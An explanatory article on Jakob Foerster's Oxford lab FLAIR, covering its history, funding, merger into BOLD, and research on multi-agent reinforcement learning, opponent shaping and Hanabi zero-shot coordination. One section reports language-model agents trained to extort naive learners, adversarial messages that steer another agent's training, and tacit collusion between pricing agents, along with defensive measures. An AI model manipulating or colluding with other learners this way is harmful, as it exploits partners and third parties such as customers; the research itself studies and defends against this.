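# FLAIR: Jakob Foerster's Oxford Lab on Multi-Agent Learning and Cooperation

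## The lab, its founder and the problem of many learning agents

FLAIR, the Foerster Lab for AI Research, was a machine-learning group in the Department of Engineering Science at the University of Oxford. Jakob Foerster led it from autumn 2021, when he joined the department, until June 2026, when the group became part of a larger, publicly funded laboratory, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which he also directs. The group studied reinforcement learning, especially what happens when several artificial agents learn in a shared environment at the same time. It asked whether such agents cooperate or exploit one another, and whether an agent trained with one set of partners can work with strangers. It also built fast simulators for these experiments and used them to search automatically for better learning algorithms.

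### Reinforcement learning with more than one learner

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes part of its surroundings and chooses an action. The surroundings change, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy, usually a neural network whose parameters determine how likely each action is after each observation. Training adjusts those parameters to make actions that led to high total reward more likely. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to try both good and bad actions.

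With a single agent, this procedure leans on an assumption that is easy to overlook, namely that the surroundings follow fixed rules. The rules may involve chance and the agent may not know them, but an action that paid off yesterday will, on average, pay off today. A second learner breaks the assumption. Suppose two agents act at once, and let P(s′ | s, a, b) stand for the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the first agent does a and the second does b. The first agent has no control over b. What it experiences is an average over the second agent's policy, π₂:

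P₁(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The rules of the game, P, stay the same, but π₂ changes with every update the second agent makes. P₁ therefore changes too, so the first agent is always adapting to an environment that has already partly changed. The same is true for the second agent. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent whose opponent favours rock will drift towards paper, the opponent will then drift towards scissors, and the two can keep cycling without ever settling.

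This causes practical problems as well as theoretical ones. Many RL systems store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, which saves a great deal of effort as long as the old experience is still accurate. When the other agents are learning too, the store fills up with records of how they used to behave. Foerster, Nantas Nardelli and colleagues devoted a 2017 conference paper to this problem.

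Most methods have ignored this problem by using what researchers call a naive learner, an agent that improves its own reward while treating the others as fixed. The research company GoodAI announced a grant to Foerster in *Scalable Environment for Artificial Intelligence and Cumulative Culture* (2022). According to that announcement, existing approaches struggle with many agents because they treat the others as an uncontrollable part of the environment, even though an agent could reason about their internal structure and communicate with them. Much of Foerster's research is about how agents can take that structure into account.

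Another response is self-play, which means training an agent with copies of itself. Because its opponent improves along with it, the agent always faces an opponent at its own level. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learned this way. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play with suitable algorithms can approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, which makes it safe against unfamiliar opponents too. Teams have no such guarantee, because copies of one agent can settle on habits that work perfectly among themselves but make no sense to anyone else.

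### Three methods from a doctorate

Foerster published research in neuroscience before he moved into machine learning. The publication list on his personal site goes back to a 2011 paper on the brain mechanisms of birdsong and includes a 2015 *Nature* paper on how the bat brain encodes head direction. The site also includes the unsolicited email to "Nando" that he says started his career in machine learning. Nando de Freitas soon became a co-author. Foerster did his doctorate at Oxford in Shimon Whiteson's group, the Whiteson Research Lab (WhiRL). Former members who appear again in this history include the doctoral students Yannis Assael, Gregory Farquhar, Tabish Rashid and Christian Schroeder de Witt, and the postdoctoral researcher Tim Rocktäschel.

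Three methods from those years are still standard reference points. All three are for teams of agents with one shared reward. During their training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm has access to all information and can pass it between agents. After training, each agent has to act on what it can observe itself.

In 2016, Foerster, Assael, de Freitas and Whiteson published DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), a method that lets agents develop their own signals. It uses backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks. Backpropagation works backwards from an error to calculate a gradient, which measures how much each parameter contributed to that error. During training, messages are continuous numbers, so the gradient can pass from the listener's network through the message into the speaker's. This trains the speaker to send messages that are more useful to the listener.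 After training, the agents send discrete symbols, and gradients no longer pass between them.

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) deals with credit. When a team of five wins, a shared reward gives no hint as to which of the five helped. COMA gives agent i the credit

A_i = Q(s, u) − Σ_{u_i′} π_i(u_i′ | τ_i) · Q(s, (u_{−i}, u_i′))

where Q is the total reward that the team can expect, u the actions all the agents took, u_{−i} the actions of everyone except i, and τ_i what agent i has observed and done so far. In words, it is the team's value minus the value the team would have had on average if this agent had acted as it might otherwise have done, with everybody else's actions held fixed. If the team can expect 10 points and the average over the agent's options is 7, the agent's credit is 3; if nothing it could have done would have mattered, the credit is zero. The paper won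 an outstanding student paper award at the AAAI conference in 2018.

Rashid is the first author of QMIX, published the same year. Each agent learns a value Q_i for its own actions, and another network combines these into a value for the team, Q_tot, under the constraint that ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0. This means the team's value never falls when an agent's own value rises, so each agent can choose the action it rates highest without consulting the others, and their joint action will also have the highest Q_tot. However, QMIX cannot properly represent a task in which the right action for one agent depends on what its teammates are doing at that moment.

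These methods made the moving target manageable by putting all the learners under one trainer with one goal. That is reasonable for a fleet of robots in a single warehouse, but much less so for agents that belong to different owners. Foerster's later research can be read as dropping these two assumptions one at a time. LOLA, a 2018 method in which an agent accounts for how its own behaviour affects another agent's learning, drops the common goal. The work on zero-shot coordination, in which agents must cooperate well the first time they meet, keeps the common goal but drops the joint training.

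### Into industry and back to Oxford

According to his official University of Oxford profile, *Jakob Foerster*, Foerster interned at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind during his doctorate, and in 2017 he was lead organiser of the first workshop on emergent communication at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The profile doesn't date the internships, but The Org's *Jakob Foerster*, in an online staff directory, dates the ones at OpenAI and DeepMind to 2017. It also lists a post at Facebook's AI research division from February 2019 to November 2021. These dates are plausible but deserve some caution, because the same entry lists him as an Oxford associate professor from October 2015, years before he became one.

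At Facebook in California, Foerster developed zero-shot coordination, using the card game Hanabi as the main testing ground. In 2019 he also received an AI chair from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. He returned to Oxford in autumn 2021 but kept his connection with Facebook, by then renamed Meta. He later split his working time between the university and Meta's research division, "50/50" according to his site.

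The lab's largest documented grant follows directly from the Facebook work. The European Research Council (ERC) awarded Foerster €2.3 million over five years to develop algorithms that let AI systems coordinate with people, for example in traffic or in warehouses where humans and robots work side by side. In the University of Oxford's *ERC Starter grant to fund development of foundational machine learning algorithms*, he said that machine learning had become very good at using computing power to beat humans at poker, chess and Go, and asked whether the same power could help them instead. He planned to work from first principles rather than from large collections of human data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Jakob Foerster* dates the award to 2023, but Oxford Sparks' *Four Oxford academics awarded European Research Council Starting Grants* (2023), the university's list of winners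 that September, does not include him, so the grant may belong to the previous round and only have begun in 2023.

The lab also received smaller grants. One from GoodAI in October 2022 paid for a search for the simplest simulated world in which many learning agents would start to build up a culture, with each generation adding to what the last had learned. JPMorgan Chase funded work on AI in finance, and Amazon funded work on language models. In 2025 Foerster and the power-systems engineer Thomas Morstyn won money from ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, to develop multi-agent RL with safeguards for the electricity grid. Morstyn called the lack of such safeguards the fundamental gap that kept industry from adopting the technique (University of Oxford, 2025). This project has perhaps the clearest safety purpose of all the lab's funded work, since a grid operator cannot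 let learning agents discover by trial and error what causes a blackout. Even with these grants, Foerster warns prospective doctoral students that funding at Oxford is a "recurrent pain point", particularly for those from overseas, and suggests that they also apply to outside charities or ask their employers.

Whiteson remained a frequent co-author of FLAIR's papers. Rocktäschel had meanwhile set up the DARK Lab (Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge) at University College London (UCL). His lab and Foerster have jointly supervised a doctoral student, Jonathan Cook, since 2022. FLAIR also worked with Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, on The AI Scientist, a system that automates the writing of research papers.

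The link to Sakana ran through Chris Lu, who began a doctorate at FLAIR in October 2021, when the lab was just starting. Lu wrote or co-wrote much of the lab's best-known work, from opponent shaping (steering what another agent learns) to the simulators, and helped write several of its grant applications. Lu interned at DeepMind in 2022 and at Sakana in May 2024, then joined OpenAI in October 2024 to work on open-ended systems and automating AI research. Two of Foerster's younger co-authors from neighbouring labs have moved to jobs closer to AI safety. Akbir Khan, a doctoral candidate at DARK who worked with FLAIR on opponent shaping, is now at Anthropic. Khan works there on scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, according to MATS's *Akbir Khan*. Schroeder de Witt, the former WhiRL student, now heads his own lab at Oxford, according to Oxford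 Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025).

Foerster has also taken a public position on the military use of AI. His site carries two open letters on German defence policy. One, to the Social Democratic Party, opposes armed drones. The other, from a group of AI researchers, calls for a "no" vote on FCAS, the European project for a new combat aircraft that would fly with drones.

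### The merger into BOLD

In June 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state's main research funder, announced two new AI laboratories with up to £60 million between them. The original plan was for one laboratory and £40 million. UCL leads SOFAIR, and Oxford leads BOLD, together with UCL and Imperial College London. Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD* puts BOLD's share at £30 million over six years. That is the maximum, because UKRI released about £8 million to each laboratory at the start and made the rest depend on an assessment in autumn 2026.

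The sums are modest by industry standards. The University of Oxford's *Job Detail*, an advertisement for research fellows, mentions more than 80 researchers. Even the full £30 million would come to roughly £60,000 a year for each of them, less than the lowest salary offered to a fellow (£65,336), although many of the 80 presumably have other funding. For its first 18 months, BOLD also has three million hours of processor time on Isambard, a national supercomputer, which is equivalent to about 230 chips running day and night. The laboratory hopes to reach the equivalent of 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips with help from government and industry. Foerster's case for BOLD is that Britain cannot outspend the largest companies on data and computing, so it should look for different ways of building AI.

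Sources differ slightly on whether FLAIR still exists. Foerster has announced that it no longer does, and in ELLIS's *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford*, a notice on the site of a European network of AI researchers, BOLD's leaders write that they have merged their groups. The University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call*, published after the merger, still names FLAIR among five groups that BOLD connects, along with WhiRL, DARK, Antoine Cully's robotics group AIRL at Imperial and Laura Toni's group LASP at UCL. The same account describes all five as forming a single lab, so the disagreement is probably more about the name than the substance.

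The leadership changed within months. In June, Oxford's computer science department announced that both professors would take part, in *Professor Anisoara Calinescu and Professor Shimon Whiteson join new UK AI research lab*. The later festival account and the recruitment notice both list Foerster, Rocktäschel, Toni, Calinescu and Cully as leaders, but not Whiteson. According to reports in 2026, Whiteson was joining Google DeepMind, which would explain the omission. Foerster remains in charge as founding director.

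The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* describes three pillars of BOLD's programme. The first, "beyond backpropagation", seeks ways to train AI with less computing power, memory and energy. FLAIR had already begun this work with evolution strategies, which try many random changes to a model's parameters and move towards the ones that score best. The second, "human-centric learning and discovery", covers systems that work with people, including as "co-scientists" that suggest ideas and test hypotheses. It includes both the coordination research behind the ERC grant and the automated research of Lu's last years at the lab. The third, "embodied learning", covers robots that must adapt with little data and only the computers they can carry, which is more Cully's field than Foerster's. Multi-agent learning, the subject Foerster is known for, does not have a separate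 pillar.

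## Shaping how another agent learns: from LOLA to language-model agents

Opponent shaping means steering what another agent learns, whether that agent is a partner or a rival. Foerster's first method of this kind, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), dates from 2017, four years before FLAIR began, when he was working at OpenAI. His students and their collaborators developed most of the successors described here and tested nearly all of them on the same small game.

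### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which each player gets -1 if both cooperate and -2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets -3. A player therefore gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, but two players who both reason this way get -2 each instead of the -1 they would have got by cooperating.

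In the iterated game, the same players meet repeatedly and remember the last round, so each can reward or punish the other. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players each earn -1 per round. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing alone, and a learning agent might end up in either equilibrium.

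A policy in this game consists of just five probabilities, those of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These are random at the start of training, so neither agent responds in any useful way to what the other just did. Since cooperating isn't reliably rewarded with cooperation, each agent earns more by defecting. Naive learners, which treat the other agent as fixed, therefore end up defecting against each other.

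### How LOLA works

Let V¹(θ¹, θ²) be the total reward agent 1 can expect, with later rounds counting for less, when the two agents' policies have parameters θ¹ and θ². A naive learner changes θ¹ in the direction that raises V¹. A LOLA agent instead tries to maximise its reward after the opponent's next learning step:

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ², and η is the size of the step that a naive opponent would take to improve its own reward V². If the step is small, this is approximately

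V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²)

Δθ² itself depends on θ¹, because what the opponent learns depends on how agent 1 plays. Differentiating through that step gives the LOLA update, with δ as agent 1's own step size:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The first added term is the update a naive learner would make. In the second, ∇₂V¹ measures how much a change in the opponent would help agent 1, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how agent 1 can alter the direction in which the opponent learns. Agent 1 gains if the opponent cooperates more, but the opponent will only learn to cooperate if doing so increases its own reward. The second term therefore pushes agent 1 towards answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Each agent still maximizes only its own reward, with no bonus for cooperating.

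Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged a reward of -1.06 per round, compared with -1.98 for pairs of naive learners. Foerster and colleagues reported tit-for-tat play rates of 81% for LOLA and 20.8% for naive learners. The 20.8% almost certainly does not mean that a fifth of the naive pairs cooperated, because their average reward is almost exactly that of constant defection. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA's tit-for-tat rate fell to 66.4% and its average reward to -1.17.

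Such gradients are hard to estimate because ordinary software for differentiating sampled rewards gets the first derivative right but loses terms from higher derivatives. In 2018, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues published DiCE, an estimator that multiplies the rewards by a factor that always equals one but whose derivatives restore the missing terms. The software can then compute derivatives of any order correctly.

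The Coin Game puts the same dilemma in a small grid world, where a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent gains one point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two. If both agents take every coin they can, they average zero. Naive learners did this, whereas about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. Those LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters. When they had to infer the other's policy from its moves, the share dropped to about 60%.

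### Two shapers on one tandem

LOLA contains an assumption that fails as soon as two LOLA agents meet: each takes the other for a naive learner. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, built a game to show the damage. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and pedal with force x and y. Their losses, which they want to keep low, are

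L¹ = (x + y)² − 2x and L² = (x + y)² − 2y

The bike moves smoothly if x and y cancel out, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Naive learners stop when neither can gain by a small change. This happens when 2(x + y) − 2 = 0, so x + y = 1. If they share the effort equally, each has a loss of 0.

Under the 2017 rule with look-ahead rate α (the assumed size of the other's learning step), the shaping term adds −4α(x + y) to each rider's gradient, and both stop at x + y = 1/(1 − 2α). With α = 0.1, x + y = 1.25, and at the symmetric point each rider's loss is 1.25² − 1.25 = 0.3125. The 2017 rule leaves out one term of the full derivative. When Letcher and colleagues kept it, the result was slightly worse, with x + y = 4/3 and an average loss of 4/9. The riders would do best together at x + y = ½, with a loss of −0.25 each, so LOLA moves them in the wrong direction. Each pedals harder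 to teach the other to ease off without allowing for the other doing the same, which Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour.

Their fix, SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping), weakens the shaping term whenever it conflicts too strongly with a more cautious rule, under which an agent predicts its opponent's step without trying to influence it. SOS brought the average tandem loss back to 0 and still mostly produced tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

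*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) addresses LOLA's false assumption about the opponent by training a pair of update rules until each correctly anticipates the other. COLA converges at larger look-ahead rates than LOLA does, but it still misses the stable points of the tandem game, so the false assumption can't fully explain why LOLA misses them.

In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that two neural networks with identical behaviour can receive quite different LOLA updates, and that LOLA with neural networks often ends in defection even in the simple game. Their method, POLA, limits how far each update changes the agent's behaviour rather than its parameters. It reaches reciprocity much more reliably than LOLA but needs many simulated games per update.

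### Treating each episode as a move

All these methods look only a step or so ahead and need to differentiate through the opponent's learning. M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), which Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) developed at Oxford, avoids both restrictions by building a larger game on top of the original one. It works as follows:

1. The two agents play a whole episode of the original game with their current policies.
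2. The opponent updates its policy in whatever way it normally learns.
3. A second-level policy, the meta-policy, looks at what happened and chooses the shaper's policy for the next episode. This choice is a single move in the larger game, and the reward for it is the shaper's total reward in that episode.
4. After many episodes (100 in the prisoner's dilemma), an ordinary training method adjusts the meta-policy to raise the sum of all those rewards.

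The shaper can now increase its total reward by giving up reward in an early episode, if doing so teaches the opponent something useful for later episodes. M-FOS does not need the opponent's learning rule or gradients. In the simple matrix games, the meta-policy did observe the opponent's current policy parameters. In the Coin Game, it observed only the effects of the opponent's moves, and it still earned 44.26 against a naive learner's -24.62.

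Lu and colleagues let the methods train against each other in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with these average rewards per round:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | -1.98 | -1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | -1.30 | -1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | -1.09 | -1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | -0.51 | -2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | -0.73 | -2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | -1.01 | -1.01 |

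The naive learner does worse here than if it had always defected, which would guarantee it at least -2. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the opponent becomes cooperative. It then alternates between defection and a policy close to extortion, and the opponent, which learns in small steps, never catches up.

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player in this game can extort the other by forcing a linear relation between their rewards that favours the extortioner, while leaving the other player better off cooperating than resisting. When Lu and colleagues gave M-FOS an opponent that always played the best response to M-FOS's next policy, M-FOS found a nearly identical strategy and earned -0.71 per round.

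The LOLA result matters because Foerster and colleagues had found in 2017 that a more sophisticated LOLA agent, one that anticipates LOLA, gained nothing against an ordinary one. They had taken this as a sign that LOLA might be hard to exploit. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisers and reported the better score. With a genetic algorithm, M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA, but with PPO, a standard RL method, it ended in near-perfect cooperation with LOLA (-1.03 and -1.02).

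Two M-FOS agents also needed help to cooperate, because training them together is unstable and the outcome depends heavily on where they start. Lu and colleagues therefore began by pairing each agent only with naive learners and gradually replaced these with the other M-FOS agent. Rival companies training their own agents would have no obvious reason to follow such a schedule.

### Larger games and more players

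M-FOS uses separate policies for shaping and for playing. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2024), Khan, Willi and colleagues replaced them with one recurrent network, which has a running memory. Their method, Shaper, keeps that memory from one episode to the next and clears it only when a series with a new opponent begins. The memory therefore holds both what the opponent just did, which tit-for-tat requires, and how the opponent has been changing, which shaping requires. They trained Shaper with evolution strategies, which worked better on long games than gradient-based RL.

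In a finite version of the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper scored -0.1 per round against a naive learner's -2.8, which is close to the worst possible score. In a grid-world version, however, both agents did well. The agents in this version collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens before they interact, and the mix they hold determines how they play. Shaper scored 22.44 per episode and its naive partner 21.49, while two naive learners scored 5.56 each. M-FOS scored 15.49 and its partner 23.88. Shaper achieved its result by taking most of the defect tokens early on, so the learner was left with cooperate tokens and learned that using them was rewarded.

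Khan and colleagues also questioned whether the Coin Game is a good test of shaping. A simpler method whose network had no memory did about as well as Shaper, because the positions of agents and coins often reveal who has just defected. A skilled agent could also win by reaching every coin first, which stops a beginner from learning anything. High scores against a naive learner in the Coin Game are therefore weak evidence of shaping.

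The amount of training required remains a serious obstacle. The meta-policy gets feedback on a strategy only after the opponent has gone through a long series of updates, and in the matrix games Lu and colleagues ran 4,096 such series in parallel. In 2024 FLAIR researchers analysed a simplified, tabular form of M-FOS and derived an upper bound on the experience it needs. The bound grows exponentially with the number of states and actions in the original game, and with the number of agents. Practical methods may do much better than this bound, but it provides little reassurance that the approach will scale to many agents.

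Experiments also suggest this. In a 2023 study with three to five players, Alexandra Souly, Willi and colleagues found that shaping led to better collective results than naive learning, but its advantage shrank as players were added. In games that needed a majority to cooperate, several shapers playing together did badly.

A method from the University of Montreal and the Mila institute is much cheaper. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, work with advantages. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation. They replace agent 1's advantage at time t with

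A*_t = A¹_t + βγ (Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A¹_k) A²_t

where γ discounts rewards over time and β sets the strength of the shaping. The bracket adds up how well things have gone for agent 1 so far. If they have gone well, agent 1 becomes more likely to take actions that benefit agent 2, and if they have gone badly, less likely. This is tit-for-tat written as a training signal, and the trained agents do play something close to it. Duque and colleagues also proved that LOLA's update has a similar form under certain conditions.

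*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for more players, in which the last part becomes a sum over all the others. The method needs no simulated learning steps, but it needs an estimate of every other player's advantage, which requires some knowledge of what the others want. In a bargaining test, Duque and colleagues made all the players' values public so that their agents wouldn't have an unfair edge over ordinary ones.

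### Language models as shapers and as targets

Until 2025 the agents in this research were small networks trained from scratch. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) of University College London adapted M-FOS and Shaper to language models. Their method, ShapeLLM, replaces the recurrent memory with text. The shaper's prompt contains the last round and a running count of all earlier outcomes, such as how often both players cooperated. Both agents were copies of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The naive learner updated after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after every five episodes.

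In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners defected and earned 1.00 each. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the naive learner 0.10. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the naive learner cooperating, and finally let it fall almost to zero. Giving one agent the extra information without training it as a shaper did not have this effect.

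The outcome was better in the stag hunt, where both players do best by hunting a stag together but a player who doubts the other will settle for a hare. Naive pairs averaged 1.30 each and mostly hunted hares, while a shaper brought both players to 3.96. The shaper's own interest coincides with the common interest in this game but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where Garcia Segura and colleagues obtained cooperation only by changing the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome. When they tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, the equilibrium moved to one where the shaper cooperates and the other model defects, so a shaper with generous goals can itself be exploited.

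Advantage Alignment has produced more encouraging results. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 in several games, including one where agents must talk before dividing goods. In that game, ordinary multi-agent training produced defectors that earned 27.5 when paired with each other. Training on the sum of everyone's rewards produced cooperators that earned 49.9, almost the maximum. An agent trained with Advantage Alignment punished an opponent that made greedy proposals and resumed cooperating once the opponent did. Prompts alone could elicit something like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but not robust cooperation in the bargaining games.

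Both studies used small models that were already dated, and ShapeLLM's agents could answer only with a single fixed token. It is an open question whether larger models are better at shaping, or harder to shape. But the UCL group did all its training on one graphics processor, so this kind of exploitation doesn't require much computing power.

### Reciprocity or exploitation

The cooperation and the extortion both come from the same objective, which is to gain more reward for oneself over the other agent's whole course of learning. Which one appears depends largely on the opponent. Reciprocity is worthwhile against an opponent that can respond in kind, while a naive learner is likely to be exploited whenever the payoffs reward it. This is worrying for safety because agents are still normally trained as naive learners.

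Having both agents shape each other doesn't guarantee that they'll cooperate either. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other, and the one who swerves loses a point to the one who doesn't. If they crash, each loses 100. Lu and colleagues found that LOLA agents tried to force the other driver to swerve by driving straight on. This worked well against naive learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged -85.96.

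Lewis Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Shaping can affect all three. It can prevent miscoordination in the stag hunt, but an agent can also use it to win a conflict by extortion. Collusion is the least obvious danger, since cooperation between the players is good only if it harms nobody outside the game. Two pricing agents that punished each other's discounts, for example, would be playing tit-for-tat while their customers paid higher prices.

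For now, the danger is limited because a shaper needs a target that keeps learning from their encounters. A language model whose parameters stay fixed after release can't be shaped this way, although it may become vulnerable if its developer later trains on the logs. Lu and colleagues named trading models and recommendation systems as possible targets for M-FOS. In related work on "adversarial cheap talk", FLAIR researchers showed that an adversary can influence what an agent learns by adding messages to its observations, without changing the game or its rewards. Developers could make such manipulation harder by controlling which encounters enter the training data and by including many different partners, so that no single partner has much influence over the next update. They could also test a learning agent against a trained shaper before release, since an agent that copes with fixed opponents,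 even one that always defects, may still lose badly to one that adapts to its learning.

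## Cooperating with an unfamiliar partner: Hanabi and zero-shot coordination

Agents with the same goal can still get in each other's way. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor both want to pass, but neither can if they keep stepping into each other's path. Agreeing on a rule beforehand would solve this, but strangers have no chance to do so. Agents trained separately face the same problem in zero-shot coordination, which Foerster has studied mostly through Hanabi.

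### A game of limited hints

In Hanabi, two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, running from 1 to 5. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. Discarding a card returns one token to the team. If a played card doesn't fit on a stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The team scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores nothing if it loses all three lives.

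A team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card it needs. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a partner uses a hint to point out a single red card, that card can probably be played now. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues argued that this makes the game a good test of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. Foerster shared the lead authorship with Nolan Bard and did the work at DeepMind.

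"The Hanabi Challenge" proposed two problems, one for teams that train together and one for teams of strangers. AI agents soon became very good at the first. The Bayesian Action Decoder, which tracks what everyone can infer from each public action, averaged 23.92 points with two players. Later search methods sample the cards a player might be holding and simulate the game from there. One of them, SPARTA, reached 24.61.

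The agents did badly on the second challenge. Bard and colleagues took agents that scored 20 or more with copies of themselves and paired them with agents from other training runs. Some scored almost zero with every new partner. Even runs with similar scores had produced different private codes. One agent used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was safe to discard, while another used them to show which card to play.

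Researchers measure this failure with cross-play, which means testing together agents that were trained in separate runs. If two runs produce the teams π and ρ, the cross-play score is

XP(π, ρ) = ½ [J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂)]

where J is the expected score and the subscripts are the two seats at the table. A large gap between self-play and cross-play means that the agents depend on conventions a stranger can't know.

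### Other-Play and the ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues, all at Facebook AI Research, asked in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) what training method several developers should agree on if they can't agree on anything else. They illustrated the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

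Self-play settles on one of the nine levers at random. Two separately trained agents then match with probability 1/9, for an expected reward of about 0.11. They would do far better with the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can both single out without labels, but self-play never chooses it.

Other-Play finds this lever by changing the training objective to

max over π of E_φ [J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

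Here φ is a random symmetry of the game, a relabelling that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. If an agent plans to pull lever 3, its relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the expected reward is 1/9. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, so choosing it gives a reward of 0.9. In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of permuting the five colours. In every training game, each agent sees the colours under its own random permutation, which stops the agents from giving "red" a private meaning.

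Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs. They started from SAD, then the strongest learning method for Hanabi, and also tried an auxiliary task of predicting whether a card is playable or safe to discard.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
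| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely lowered self-play scores and greatly improved cross-play scores. However, the auxiliary task alone improved cross-play slightly more, probably because it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards. Agents trained with Other-Play can also still develop codes that don't depend on any particular colour. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

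Foerster himself co-wrote a more fundamental objection, *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). The paper considers a two-round game with two levers, in which players gain a point for matching and lose one for not matching. In the first round, they can only guess. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either rule gives an expected total of ½, and Other-Play does not favor either one. But if one player repeats and the other switches after matching in the first round, they never match in the second, and the expected total falls to −½.

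Treutlein and colleagues first repaired the method by adding a tie-breaker. Each developer trains several policies, scores them with the same randomly generated function and keeps the highest-scoring one. They proved that this is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues had defined it. They then argued that the definition must be wrong, because a shared random function is the kind of arbitrary agreement that zero-shot coordination should rule out. They suggested letting developers share only high-level ideas, not code or random seeds, but admitted that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

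Most experiments had used a single team's code and changed only the random seed. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this made Other-Play look better than it was. They built 22 variants of the training code and kept the 11 that learned to play competently. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from different ones. This is reassuring, but one team wrote all the variants, and code from independent developers might differ in ways that team didn't think of.

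### Off-Belief Learning

Other-Play has to be told the game's symmetries, and it only removes conventions that break them. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, went after conventions of every kind by controlling how an agent interprets what its partner has done. This was again work at Facebook AI Research, before FLAIR began. The method has four steps:

1. Start with a policy π₀ that acts completely at random.
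2. Train a belief model to estimate a player's hidden cards on the assumption that π₀ chose all past actions. A random player's choice of hint reveals nothing about its intentions, so a hint that a card is green means only that the card is green.
3. Train a new policy, π₁, to act as well as possible under those beliefs, assuming that everybody will follow π₁ from now on.
4. Put π₁ in the place of π₀ and repeat. The level-2 agent interprets past actions as those of a sensible level-1 player, and so on upwards.

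In symbols, if τ is what a player has seen and done so far, the value of action a in step 3 is

Q(a | τ) = E_{s ∼ B₀(τ)} [R(s, a) + V_{π₁}(s′)]

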